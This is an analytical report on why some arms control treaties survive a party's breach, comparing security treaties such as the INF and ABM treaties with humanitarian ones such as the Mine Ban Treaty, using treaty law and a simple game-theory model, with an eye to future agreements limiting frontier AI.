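# Why some arms treaties survive a defection: security and humanitarian agreements compared, and what follows for limits on frontier AI

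## What is an arms control agreement, and what counts as one lasting?

An arms control agreement is a commitment between states to limit the weapons they own, make, test, trade or use. Some agreements ended soon after one party broke the terms or left, while others survived violations that killed people. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 (INF Treaty), in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles, ended in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of a breach that Russia denied. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a nearly worldwide ban, is still in force even though Syria, a member since 2013, used chemical weapons in its civil war.

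A common explanation for the difference is that states that accept limits for their own security do so only as long as their rivals do, so one cheat can end the agreement. By the same reasoning, a rival's cheating is no excuse for leaving a treaty that exists to spare civilians, since a mine does the same harm whoever lays it. The explanation is plausible, but testing it requires first settling which treaties belong in which group and what it means for a treaty to survive. Both questions are harder than the two cases above suggest.

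### What the agreements cover

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025), a thesis on a century of agreements between European rivals, cites a broad definition of arms control as any agreement by which states regulate part of their military capability. The definition covers very different promises, including numerical limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article on why great powers negotiate limits, gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan six tons of battleship for every ten the United States had.

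The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but left states free to manufacture and store them. The INF Treaty went further and banned possession. It required each party to eliminate its ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and forbade both parties to build or flight-test any more (Reagan Library, 1987).

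Breaches of a ban on use are usually easier to detect than breaches of a ban on possession. A state can keep banned weapons in a warehouse for years before anyone notices. People tend to witness the use of such weapons, even if proving who was responsible takes a long time.

### How humanitarian arms control grew

During the Cold War the two superpowers kept arms control focused on nuclear war. Erickson's *Changing History?* traces what became of the smaller states and relief organisations that wanted to discuss other weapons. In 1973 participants in a meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that some uses of anti-personnel landmines, which kill or maim foot soldiers, could have indiscriminate effects. Governments then argued over whether the mines themselves were the problem or whether a self-destruct mechanism would solve it, and the 1977 protocols to the Geneva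 Conventions contained no weapons restrictions. A 1980 UN convention restricted where and how armies could lay mines, but critics said it had many loopholes.

The next attempt began in 1992, when six humanitarian organisations from outside the traditional disarmament world founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The campaigners gathered evidence of harm to civilians, told survivors' stories and brought in retired military leaders to argue that mines had little strategic value. When a UN review conference failed to agree on a total ban in 1996, Canada invited the states that wanted one to negotiate elsewhere, without the consensus rule that gave every objector a veto. The organisers refused the exceptions the United States asked for, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997.

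After the landmine treaty, states adopted a ban on cluster munitions (weapons that scatter small explosives over a wide area) in 2008, a treaty on the arms trade in 2013 and a ban on nuclear weapons in 2017. Docherty, a chronicler of the movement, says that a distinct approach called "humanitarian disarmament" began with the landmine treaty. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach as putting the security of people, rather than of states, first.

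Erickson argues that the landmine ban emerged in the 1990s rather than the 1970s partly because nobody knew in the early 1990s what order would replace the Cold War one, and small states had room to lead. She adds that landmines had low strategic value overall, and that the great powers that disliked the ban didn't try very hard to block it. They fought harder over the cluster munition and arms trade treaties, and managed to weaken both. Most states therefore gave up rather little in the founding case of humanitarian arms control, and any comparison with nuclear treaties has to allow for that.

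### Security, humanitarian and mixed treaties

A security treaty is an arms agreement whose parties accept limits chiefly because their rivals accept them too. A humanitarian treaty is justified chiefly by the harm a weapon does to people, whoever uses it. Mixed treaties, such as the bans on chemical and biological weapons, have both justifications. Garcia draws a similar line between "humanitarian security regimes" and traditional arms control.

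The word "chiefly" is a problem because governments seldom agree on why they sign. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes three rival purposes, each based on a different theory of why wars happen. People who blame arms industries and the militarism around them want disarmament. People who blame particular weapons, especially those that reward striking first, want stability. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning terms that keep those states weaker.

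The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 (ABM Treaty), which restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, had all three purposes. Secretary of State William Rogers wanted it for stability, because he believed that such defences upset deterrence and can tempt their owner to strike first. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, by contrast, expected American technology to win a race in missile defence and initially proposed a dozen sites. Then the Senate approved the first phase of funding only on the vice-president's casting vote. Laird and his deputy concluded that Congress would pay for only two sites in the near future, and they then supported a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same level.

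Officials who shared Laird's outlook also insisted on a clause that let either party leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake, and the United States used it three decades later. By the 1980s nuclear disarmers had embraced the treaty too, because they thought deep cuts in offensive missiles were possible only while both sides remained vulnerable. Some of the treaty's American supporters therefore saw it as a permanent safeguard, while others saw it as a way to buy time. The Soviet leadership's aims are less clear because the documents are scarce.

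The official reasons for controlling a weapon also change. Governments had treated nuclear weapons as a matter of national security for decades, but from 2010 the Red Cross, campaigners and sympathetic states began to present them as primarily a humanitarian issue. Docherty (2018), in *A 'light for all humanity'*, credits this humanitarian approach with inspiring the 2017 ban, which 122 countries adopted. Both security treaties and a humanitarian treaty now cover nuclear weapons.

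A workable rule for sorting can't depend on reading minds. It can look at three features of a treaty as they stood when states adopted it:

- the main reasons in the preamble;
- who pressed for the treaty, whether rival governments or campaigners and states with no stake in the rivalry;
- whether the duties are reciprocal (each party owes them on condition that the others perform theirs) or non-reciprocal (each party owes them whatever the others do).

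Where all three point the same way, the treaty is a security or a humanitarian one. Where they disagree, it is mixed.

The INF Treaty counts as a security treaty. Its stated objective is strategic stability, although its preamble begins with the devastation that nuclear war would bring to all mankind. Two rival governments negotiated it and took on reciprocal duties to cut their missile stocks on the same timetable and report those stocks to each other.

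The Mine Ban Treaty, which the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS) reproduces as *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, is written almost entirely as a humanitarian agreement. Its preamble opens with the hundreds of people whom mines kill or maim every week and credits the Red Cross and the landmine campaign by name. Its first article binds each party "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep the weapon. The only security reason is in the preamble, which calls a total ban "an important confidence-building measure".

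The Chemical Weapons Convention has features of both security and humanitarian agreements. Its preamble, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, refers both to general disarmament under international control and to excluding chemical weapons "for the sake of all mankind". Governments led the negotiation, but each state's duties hold whatever other states do.

The third feature has to come from the treaty's text, not from what happened later. If one called a treaty reciprocal because its parties left after a breach, the claim that reciprocal treaties collapse would be true by definition. Humanitarian treaties are also usually open to every state, so it's easy to mistake an effect of their wide membership for an effect of their purpose. Lippert contrasts contract-like agreements between adversaries with universal agreements that try to set global norms. His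 examples of the universal kind include the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, though few people would call the non-proliferation treaty humanitarian.

### Ways to defect

Defection means any act by which a party stops honouring the limits. A state can cheat in secret, as Germany and Japan did under the arms limits of the interwar years. Syria apparently did so too; *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Arab News, 2026) reports the discovery of dozens of chemical weapons there. A state can also breach the treaty openly, but governments rarely admit to this, so whether a breach counts as secret or open often depends on how much others can prove. A party can suspend the treaty, declaring that it will stop applying the terms for a time without leaving. It can also withdraw lawfully under the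 treaty's own terms, usually after a period of notice. If the treaty has an end date, a party can refuse to renew it, which ends the limits without breaking any promise.

One crisis can involve several of these. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that the United States found a "material breach" in December 2018, both governments suspended the treaty the following February, and the United States withdrew in August. Accounts differ on which of these events was the defection. Esper called the withdrawal a direct result of sustained Russian violations (*Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, 2019). The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed an American propaganda campaign for the crisis (The Pioneer, *Russian Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the United States*, 2019). Anyone who counts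 the treaties that collapsed after a breach has to take a position on disputes like this one.

A non-party, a state that never joined a treaty, cannot defect from it, because its use of the banned weapon breaks no promise under the treaty. That use does affect stigma, the political and moral damage a state suffers for having or using a condemned weapon. Docherty and colleagues list stigmatising the use of cluster munitions by non-parties among the campaign's current aims. But use by a non-party is weak evidence of how a treaty copes when a member defects. Counting only defections by members also creates a selection problem. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, so some of the states with the most reason to defect from it never could.

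### Three measures of lasting

Durability has three parts. Legal force is whether the treaty still binds its members. Membership is how many states belong, and whether they include the ones that matter most for the weapon. Compliance is whether the members do what they promised.

A treaty can remain in force and keep a member that violates it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has with Syria. In January 2026, investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people whom they could name (OPCW, 2026). An OPCW progress report covering the weeks to 23 March still sets out Syria's obligations as a State Party (OPCW, 2026).

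States also sometimes follow a treaty they haven't joined. The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 members in 2017, and Erickson observes that many of the powerful states outside it have generally complied with its provisions.

Compliance is the hardest of the three to measure. The Kafr Zeita finding came more than nine years after the attack, and the team that made it has no authority to rule that a state violated the convention. That decision belongs to the organisation's policy-making bodies. Whether a treaty keeps its legal force after a withdrawal depends on how many members it has. When one of two rivals leaves a treaty between them, the other is no longer bound. The Russian Foreign Ministry, in the statement that The Pioneer carried, treated the INF Treaty as void from the day the United States left. A treaty with 160 members can lose several and stay in force, so a simple count of which treaties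 survive will favour the large ones, whatever their purpose.

### Why frontier AI enters the comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The case for limiting it by agreement starts from the concern that the risks of accident, misuse and harm to security grow with the systems' capabilities. One possible limit is a compute cap, a ceiling on the computation used to train a system. Governments also have a military interest in the question, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) treats arms control as one possible approach to the risks of AI in military use.

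Researchers have no treaty limiting frontier AI to study, so they look to older arms treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses the nuclear record because it includes more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements, which let parties check on each other. Outside the nuclear field, only two major arms control or non-proliferation agreements since 1945 have had such requirements, and one of them, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, is defunct.

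*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* says that states generally rely on reciprocity to hold these agreements together, because no outside authority can force them to comply. This gets harder when many actors can obtain the technology and one defection gives the others a reason to follow. The paper makes no exception for humanitarian treaties. If it is right, treaties of both kinds would need reciprocity to survive, which casts some doubt on the common explanation.

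## Why would the reason for a treaty affect whether it survives a breach?

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets default rules for how states make and end agreements, predates the campaign against landmines. It already contained a version of the idea that a state may drop an arms limit when its rival cheats but must go on protecting people whatever the enemy does. Game theory gives a separate reason for the same idea, and also suggests when it should fail.

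### What the law allows after a breach

Article 60 of the convention applies only to a material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the law doesn't permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The convention builds on the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists. The text explains that the commission chose "material" over "fundamental" to include secondary provisions that a party had considered essential when it joined. On that reasoning, refusing to admit inspectors could be a material breach even if nobody had built a weapon.

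If a treaty has only two parties, either can invoke a material breach by the other as a ground for ending or suspending it. If it has more, the parties other than the violator can end or suspend it only if they all agree, but a party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

That last remedy doesn't help much against a state that is rearming. A country that responds by building its own missiles also breaks its promise to every other party. Article 60(2)(c) therefore allows any party except the violator to suspend the treaty between itself and all the others if a material breach "radically changes the position of every party". The commission's example was a disarmament treaty, where one party's breach tends to undermine the arrangement for all of them.

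Article 60(5) exempts provisions on "the protection of the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character from these rights to end or suspend, and it specifically includes bans on reprisals against the people such treaties protect. If one army kills its prisoners, the other may not treat its own duty to prisoners as suspended. The 1966 draft had no such paragraph. The commission had concluded that general law-making treaties shouldn't be treated differently simply because they are law-making, and it observed that the Geneva Conventions allow a state to denounce them even without a breach. Article 60(5) doesn't affect that right to denounce.

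Lawyers often explain the difference using three categories of obligation from Gerald Fitzmaurice, the commission's special rapporteur on treaties in the late 1950s. Reciprocal obligations, in his narrow sense, are exchanges between pairs of states, such as mutual privileges for diplomats. If one state stops honouring them, the other can stop honouring them in return. Interdependent obligations, such as disarmament, make sense only if every party performs them. Integral obligations, such as the duty not to commit genocide, bind each state regardless of what the others do. The obligations in security treaties are mostly reciprocal or interdependent, while the argument that humanitarian treaties can survive a breach is that their obligations are integral.

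It is unclear whether a ban on a weapon falls under Article 60(5) or Article 60(2)(c). The Mine Ban Treaty exists to protect people, which is an argument for putting it under 60(5). But a duty to destroy a stockpile concerns objects rather than people in an enemy's hands, and the commission gave disarmament treaties as its example for 60(2)(c) without excluding those with a humanitarian purpose. A lawyer could also split the treaty, since Article 60(5) exempts "provisions" and not whole treaties. States might then be able to suspend the ban on storing mines but not the ban on using them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is even harder to classify because it is a mixed treaty. Article 60(4) also preserves whatever a treaty itself provides about breaches. One could read the promise "never under any circumstances" to use or keep mines as ruling out suspension, though this too is only an argument.

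The commission agreed that no breach, however serious, automatically ends a treaty, and this holds even for a plain disarmament treaty. Under the United Nations convention, a state that wants to respond to a breach must notify the other parties and normally wait three months for objections. It loses the right to invoke the breach if it knew the facts and continued to treat the treaty as in force. If it suspends the treaty, it must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption.

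Helfer (2012) points out in *Terminating Treaties* that leaving under a withdrawal clause is a different legal act from responding to a breach. Governments have reasons to blur the two. The International Law Commission found that in many cases the departing state had decided to leave on other grounds and alleged a violation mainly as a pretext. So when a government cites a breach as it leaves, that is weak evidence that the breach made it leave.

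### A model of the choice

The usual way to model the problem is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two states decide each year whether to honour a ban or to have the weapon. Four payoffs describe how well a state does, and the numbers here are only illustrative:

- T, the temptation, is 5. A state gets it by having the weapon while its rival complies.
- R, the reward, is 3. Each state gets it if both comply.
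- P, the punishment, is 1. Each state gets it if both have the weapon.
- S, often called the sucker's payoff, is 0. A state gets it by complying while its rival has the weapon.

If the states met only once, each would do better with the weapon whatever the other did, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. They would end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

Repetition gives them a way out. Suppose each state complies until the other defects, and then never complies again. How well this works depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It runs from 0, for a state that ignores the future, towards 1. Complying for ever is worth R/(1−δ). Defecting is worth T once and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1−δ). Complying is at least as good when

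δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.6, complying is worth more than defecting (7.5 versus 6.5). With δ at 0.4, defecting is worth more (about 5.7 versus 5), so the treaty fails.

In this version, the states comply only because they expect cheating to end the treaty. A security treaty therefore works only if a breach can end it, though the end need not be permanent. Two years of punishment followed by an agreed return to compliance would still deter cheating if δ were at least about 0.62. The theory predicts a serious response to a breach, which could be a suspension that both sides later lift.

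Now add a cost, c, that a state bears for having the weapon. It might come from stigma or the state's own scruples, and outsiders can also impose it. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an article on the targeting of civilians, argues that states at war comply when they expect third states to coerce them if they don't. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of the book he published in 2014, Morrow (2009) similarly argues that states keep their wartime commitments when the military benefit of breaking them is smaller than the "audience costs", the penalty leaders face from their publics or other governments.

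The table shows how large c must be for a state that considers only the current year. In the last row the rival is also a military threat, which lowers S from 0 to −3, because being unarmed is worse against a rival that attacks than against one that only cheats.

| Rival's behaviour | Payoff for complying | Payoff for having the weapon | State complies if c is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 3 | 5 − c | 2 |
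| Defects, poses no threat | 0 | 1 − c | 1 |
| Defects and threatens | −3 | 1 − c | 4 |

A state with a c of 2 honours the ban in peacetime whether or not its rival does. Once the rival is both armed and threatening, the same state gets −3 by complying and −1 by having the weapon, so it defects even though its scruples are as strong as before. The main qualification to the claim that humanitarian treaties survive defection is that they may do so only while the defection isn't dangerous.

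Suspicion that a rival is armed can be enough to lead a threatened state to stop complying. If the state puts the probability at q, the c needed to keep it in compliance under threat is 2 + 2q, so even odds raise the requirement from 2 to 3. In peacetime the requirement is 2 − q, so a state whose c is already 2 complies whatever it suspects. The model therefore gives a reason for verification in humanitarian treaties too, at least among members that fear one another.

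Scruples also affect how well the threat of retaliation works. If both states have a c of 0.5, they gain less from cheating, and the threat deters it at a discount factor as low as 0.375, instead of 0.5. But a c above 1 undermines the threat. A state with a c of 1.5 would lose by arming in response to peacetime cheating, and a rival with no scruples can work this out. The rival could then cheat every year, getting 5 each time while the scrupulous state got 0.

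The humanitarian argument treats c as fixed, which may be its weakest assumption. Voters and allies who would condemn a government for using a weapon first may forgive it for using one in response. If they do, c falls after a rival's breach, and a duty that looked unconditional depends on reciprocity.

### What should happen if the theory is right

After a proven material breach of a security treaty, we should expect the other parties to suspend it, leave it or copy the breach fairly soon. After a breach of a humanitarian treaty, we should expect them to stay and keep complying, even if they could easily rearm. Members that could easily rearm are the harder test, because a member with no use for the weapon will comply in any case.

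If the theory is right, the states that abandon a humanitarian treaty will be those facing an armed enemy, and they will leave when the danger grows rather than when some distant member violates the treaty. The enemy need not be a member. Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban during its war with Russia, which never joined, is one case to test this against. If members far from any threat also left, c would have to be lower than the theory assumes.

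The model also allows a rival explanation. If a weapon is of little use, T is only slightly larger than R, and almost any cost will keep states from wanting it. If T falls from 5 to 3.5, a c of 0.5 is enough to do this between states that comply. A ban on such a weapon should last whatever reason its preamble gives. This explanation could apply to the landmine ban, since, as Erickson points out, landmines have low strategic value.

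### Reciprocity in the laws of war

The rules that protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians in wartime are the clearest example of duties that hold regardless of the enemy's conduct. If humanitarian purpose replaces reciprocity anywhere, it should do so there. But Peeler, in a dissertation on the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, identifies many places where the law retains expectations of reciprocity. States' behavior is a larger problem for the theory.

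Morrow and Hyeran Jo collected data on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, around 1900, to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of enemies that fought each other, and judged each side's conduct towards the other on nine issues, including aerial bombing, chemical and biological weapons, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. They combined two of their scores, for the gravity and frequency of violations, into four levels of compliance. Full compliance means no reported violations, high compliance means only minor violations or infrequent major ones, low compliance means frequent major violations, and noncompliance means violations so extensive that the side effectively ignored the standard.

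Of the 947 judgements based on evidence, 41% were of full compliance, 32% of high compliance, 21% of low compliance and 6% of noncompliance. Enemies tended to comply at similar levels. They were at the same level in 580 of 1,066 comparisons, which count each pair twice, once from each side, and more than one level apart in only 76.

Two sides could behave similarly because of a common cause, such as an unusually brutal war. Morrow's statistical analysis controls for the intensity of the war, the balance of power, the type of government and the issue. It also tries to correct for each side's influence on the other's conduct. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, a side's compliance fell by about one level if its enemy went from full compliance to noncompliance. Sides responded to the enemy's conduct between 28% and 162% more strongly in these cases than when only one or neither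 had ratified. Joint ratification therefore seems to have made retaliation more likely once one side broke the treaty, though it also made full compliance somewhat more common.

After one side's first violation, the estimated chance that the other would commit its own was over 40% on the following day, about five in six within five days, and 95% within a month. Morrow could date the violations but couldn't show that the second side meant to retaliate. He also couldn't trace individual exchanges, since armies conceal atrocities and no complete list exists. His scores describe conduct over a whole war, and he says the pattern was looser than tit for tat.

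His search for one-sided restraint is more damaging to the humanitarian theory. He looked for cases in which one side had full or high compliance while its enemy frequently committed major violations. In many of them the restrained side had little ability to retaliate, as with countries that had hardly any aircraft. Only seven cases involved a conscious decision not to respond, and all seven concerned the enemy's wounded. States that could retaliate but had a c large enough to stop them seem to have been rare.

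Overall compliance by the two enemies was worst when only one had ratified the treaty. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, a journal article on the same question, Morrow finds that democracies that ratify are more likely to comply, while ratification doesn't affect other governments. In the book draft, he reasons that a democracy that is alone in ratifying may be unwilling to retaliate, which weakens deterrence. Its enemy can then exploit its restraint, as the rival of the state with a c of 1.5 can. The results lean toward this explanation, but the cases are few and only one of the differences is statistically significant.

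In the Second World War, Germany and its Western enemies had ratified the treaties on prisoners of war, but the Soviet Union had not. About 4% of the Western prisoners in German camps died, and 57% of the Soviet ones. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, quotes these figures from the book and presents the contrast as the clearest illustration of Morrow's theory. It can't be a clean test of that theory, because Nazi racial policy gave Germany a reason to kill Soviet prisoners whether or not the Soviet Union had ratified the treaties.

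In Morrow's data, the rules on chemical and biological weapons have the best compliance record and the rules protecting civilians have the worst, though one might expect civilian protection to have the best if moral concern held the rules together. He attributes the difference to who is able to break the rule. Any armed soldier can kill a civilian against orders, and the enemy can't easily tell one soldier's crime from a change of policy, so retaliation may start by mistake. Soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it. This is encouraging for weapons bans in general, but the reason has little to do with whether their purpose is humanitarian.

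But Morrow's evidence comes entirely from wars, which are the hardest case in the model and need a c of 4. One-sided restraint could still be common in peacetime, even though he found little of it in war. His data also measure compliance, which is only one part of durability. States violated the laws of war on one issue while observing them on others, and Morrow found little sign that a breach on one issue regularly led the enemy to retaliate on another. States also stayed in the treaties; Chilton counts 196 signatories to the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

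In *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, the published version of his main empirical chapter, Morrow (2014) still says that the threat of reciprocity enforces restraint when self-control fails. Chilton doubts how far this extends. Nearly every state has now ratified the main treaties, so ratification no longer reveals much about a government's intentions, and most recent wars have been within countries rather than between them. He also points out that human rights treaties are hard to explain if compliance depends on reciprocal penalties. A government that tortures its own citizens gives its neighbours no reason to torture theirs. A landmine ban looks like a human rights treaty to a member with no enemies nearby, but much more like the laws of war to one that expects an invasion.

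## What happened to security treaties when a party broke them or left?

Six agreements between military rivals test what the reciprocity theory predicts will follow a breach. All six have ended or lost their most important members, but several lasted many years after a breach. The clearest violation, which the violator later admitted, didn't end the treaty.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 five naval powers agreed to long-term limits on their battleship tonnage: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio was 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, though popular histories often give the last two figures as 1.75. The treaty also banned battleships over 35,000 tons and battleship guns larger than 16 inches.

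Japan cheated on the Washington Naval Treaty, mainly by building cruisers heavier than the 10,000 tons allowed, but the treaty ended because Japan would no longer accept a smaller navy than the United States and Britain were allowed. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the lower ratio from the start. In talks in London in the autumn of 1934, Japan asked for one common ceiling for all the main navies, and the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. The treaty required two years' notice and could not end before 31 December 1936, so Japan left at the earliest date allowed. Under the treaty's terms, one party's notice ended it for all five.

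The Japanese naval staff had already asked for designs of a battleship with 18-inch guns. Japan walked out of the conference on a successor treaty in January 1936, and two months later the United States, Britain and France signed one without it. The new treaty dropped the ratios, kept the 35,000-ton limit and cut the maximum gun calibre to 14 inches, but it would restore the previous gun limit if Japan or Italy did not join. Japan stayed out, and in 1938, after it refused to disclose what it was building, the three signatories raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. By then Japan was building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

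The remaining limits therefore loosened in steps as the other parties reacted to Japan. A related treaty of 1930 also had rules, with no end date, to protect the crews of merchant ships from submarines. These rules remained legally in force, but both sides ignored them in the Second World War.

### The ABM Treaty and the radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty barred both superpowers from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. It allowed each two defended areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built one in North Dakota to protect missile silos and shut it down in 1976, months after it began operating.

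The ABM Treaty restricted radars as well as interceptors. Large radars take years to build, so a country that already had them in the right places could add interceptors and have a national defence fairly quickly. Article VI therefore required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, where it could warn of an attack but would be poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

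In the summer of 1983 American satellites detected a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The nearest border, with Mongolia, was about 750 kilometres away, and the radar faced away from it, across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty's location rule did not cover. American officials pointed out that it looked like a known Soviet early-warning radar at Pechora. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he called it a violation without qualification.

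The United States had a good legal case for ending or suspending the treaty, and it also had a motive. In March 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences, including some based in space. The treaty barred the United States from deploying such defences. In October 1985 his administration adopted a looser reading that would at least let it test space-based systems. If a breach were enough to end a security treaty, this breach should have ended the treaty.

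The administration stayed in the treaty, partly because many in Congress opposed the looser reading. The radar also made little military difference, since it was years from working and a single badly placed radar could not defend the whole country. The Soviet government let three members of Congress inside in September 1987, and they judged it poorly suited to directing a battle against incoming missiles. An early-warning radar in that location still violated Article VI.

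Each side used the dispute to bargain. The Soviet Union complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain, which the United States described as upgrades of stations that predated the treaty. In October 1987 the Soviet Union halted construction at Krasnoyarsk, then offered to dismantle the radar if the United States returned to the strict reading of the treaty. It later proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research. The United States rejected these offers. At the treaty's review conference in August 1988, it said that it would not conclude what became START, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, and it reserved the right to declare a material breach.

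In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that the Soviet Union would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. The next month he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, and said the leadership had needed four years to establish the facts. According to later Soviet accounts, the planners had known that the treaty restricted where they could build it, but a lawful site farther north would have meant building on permafrost at much greater cost. Crews dismantled the radar in the early 1990s, and the two governments signed START in July 1991.

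The treaty stayed in force for the six years before the Soviet concession, even though the Soviet Union was in breach and the United States knew it. Those years are firmer evidence than the concession itself, which may not have been the result of American patience. The United States did have something to withhold, and the Soviet Union, worried about Reagan's programme, wanted the treaty to last. But Mikhail Gorbachev was giving ground on many Cold War disputes at the time, and an earlier Soviet leader might never have conceded.

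By the late 1990s the main pressure on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came from the United States. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998, and American concern shifted from the Russian arsenal to small arsenals held by hostile states. The Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited national missile defence, but Russia refused. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. He cited the danger from terrorists and states seeking weapons of mass destruction. He did not accuse Russia of cheating, and the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk had been gone for about a decade.

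President Vladimir Putin called the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. Yet three weeks earlier, Putin and President George W. Bush had signed a new treaty cutting each country's deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than half of the 100 that the ABM Treaty allowed at one site, though it had built them to defend the whole country.

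The more serious consequences of the American withdrawal may have come later. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to it. He had reasons to blame the withdrawal whatever the weapons' real origin, but Russia had complained about missile defence throughout the intervening years. Considering only what Russia did in 2002 would probably understate the harm from ending the treaty.

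### The INF Treaty

By June 1991 the two parties to the INF Treaty had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The later dispute was about the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile. The treaty let a party test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile at sea or on aircraft. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had used this exception as cover. By their account, Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to a shorter range. Each test might look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

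Russia said the missile could not reach 500 kilometres and displayed a launch canister to reporters and military attachés in January 2019. It also argued that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. It stayed in for more than four years and pressed Russia to return to compliance, much as it had pressed the Soviet Union over Krasnoyarsk, but Russia never conceded. A different president decided to leave, and his advisers also disliked the treaty for other reasons. China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the ranges the treaty barred the United States from having. In 2011, three years before the accusation against Russia, John Bolton, who was national security adviser when the United States left, had publicly argued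 for leaving, partly because of China.

Sixteen days after the treaty ended in August 2019, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty had banned. Putin promised not to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had not done so. NATO governments dismissed the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Still, the United States did not send a launcher of this class abroad until April 2024, when it took one to the Philippines for an exercise.

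Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. In August 2025 it said it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, and that December it announced that the Oreshnik was in service in Belarus. Ukrainian officials said in 2025 that Russia had also fired the 9M729 at Ukraine, once over more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the American accusation about that missile was correct. Some restraint lasted for about five years after the treaty ended, but neither side had promised it in a form the other could rely on.

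### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), signed in November 1990, set equal limits on the weapons NATO and the Warsaw Pact could have between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each bloc could have up to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The parties got rid of more than 50,000 weapons in the first few years.

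The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe survived an early breach. It set separate limits on heavy weapons in the northern and southern flanks, and Russia still had too many there when the deadline for reductions arrived in November 1995, partly because of the war in Chechnya. The other parties agreed to redraw the flank zone so that Russia's forces would fit within the limits. This kept the treaty in force, but it may have taught Russia that it could change the terms through pressure.

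A 1999 update to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe replaced the limits on the two blocs with national ceilings, since the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and some of its former members had joined NATO. NATO countries would not ratify the update until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised. Russia said that ratification and the troop withdrawals were separate issues. In December 2007 it suspended the original treaty, although the treaty allows parties only to leave, not to suspend it.

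Russia stopped accepting inspections and sending data. The NATO members kept applying the treaty to Russia and one another for almost four years. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped accepting Russian inspections and sending Russia data, but continued to do both with the other members. This limited response was possible because the treaty had some thirty members.

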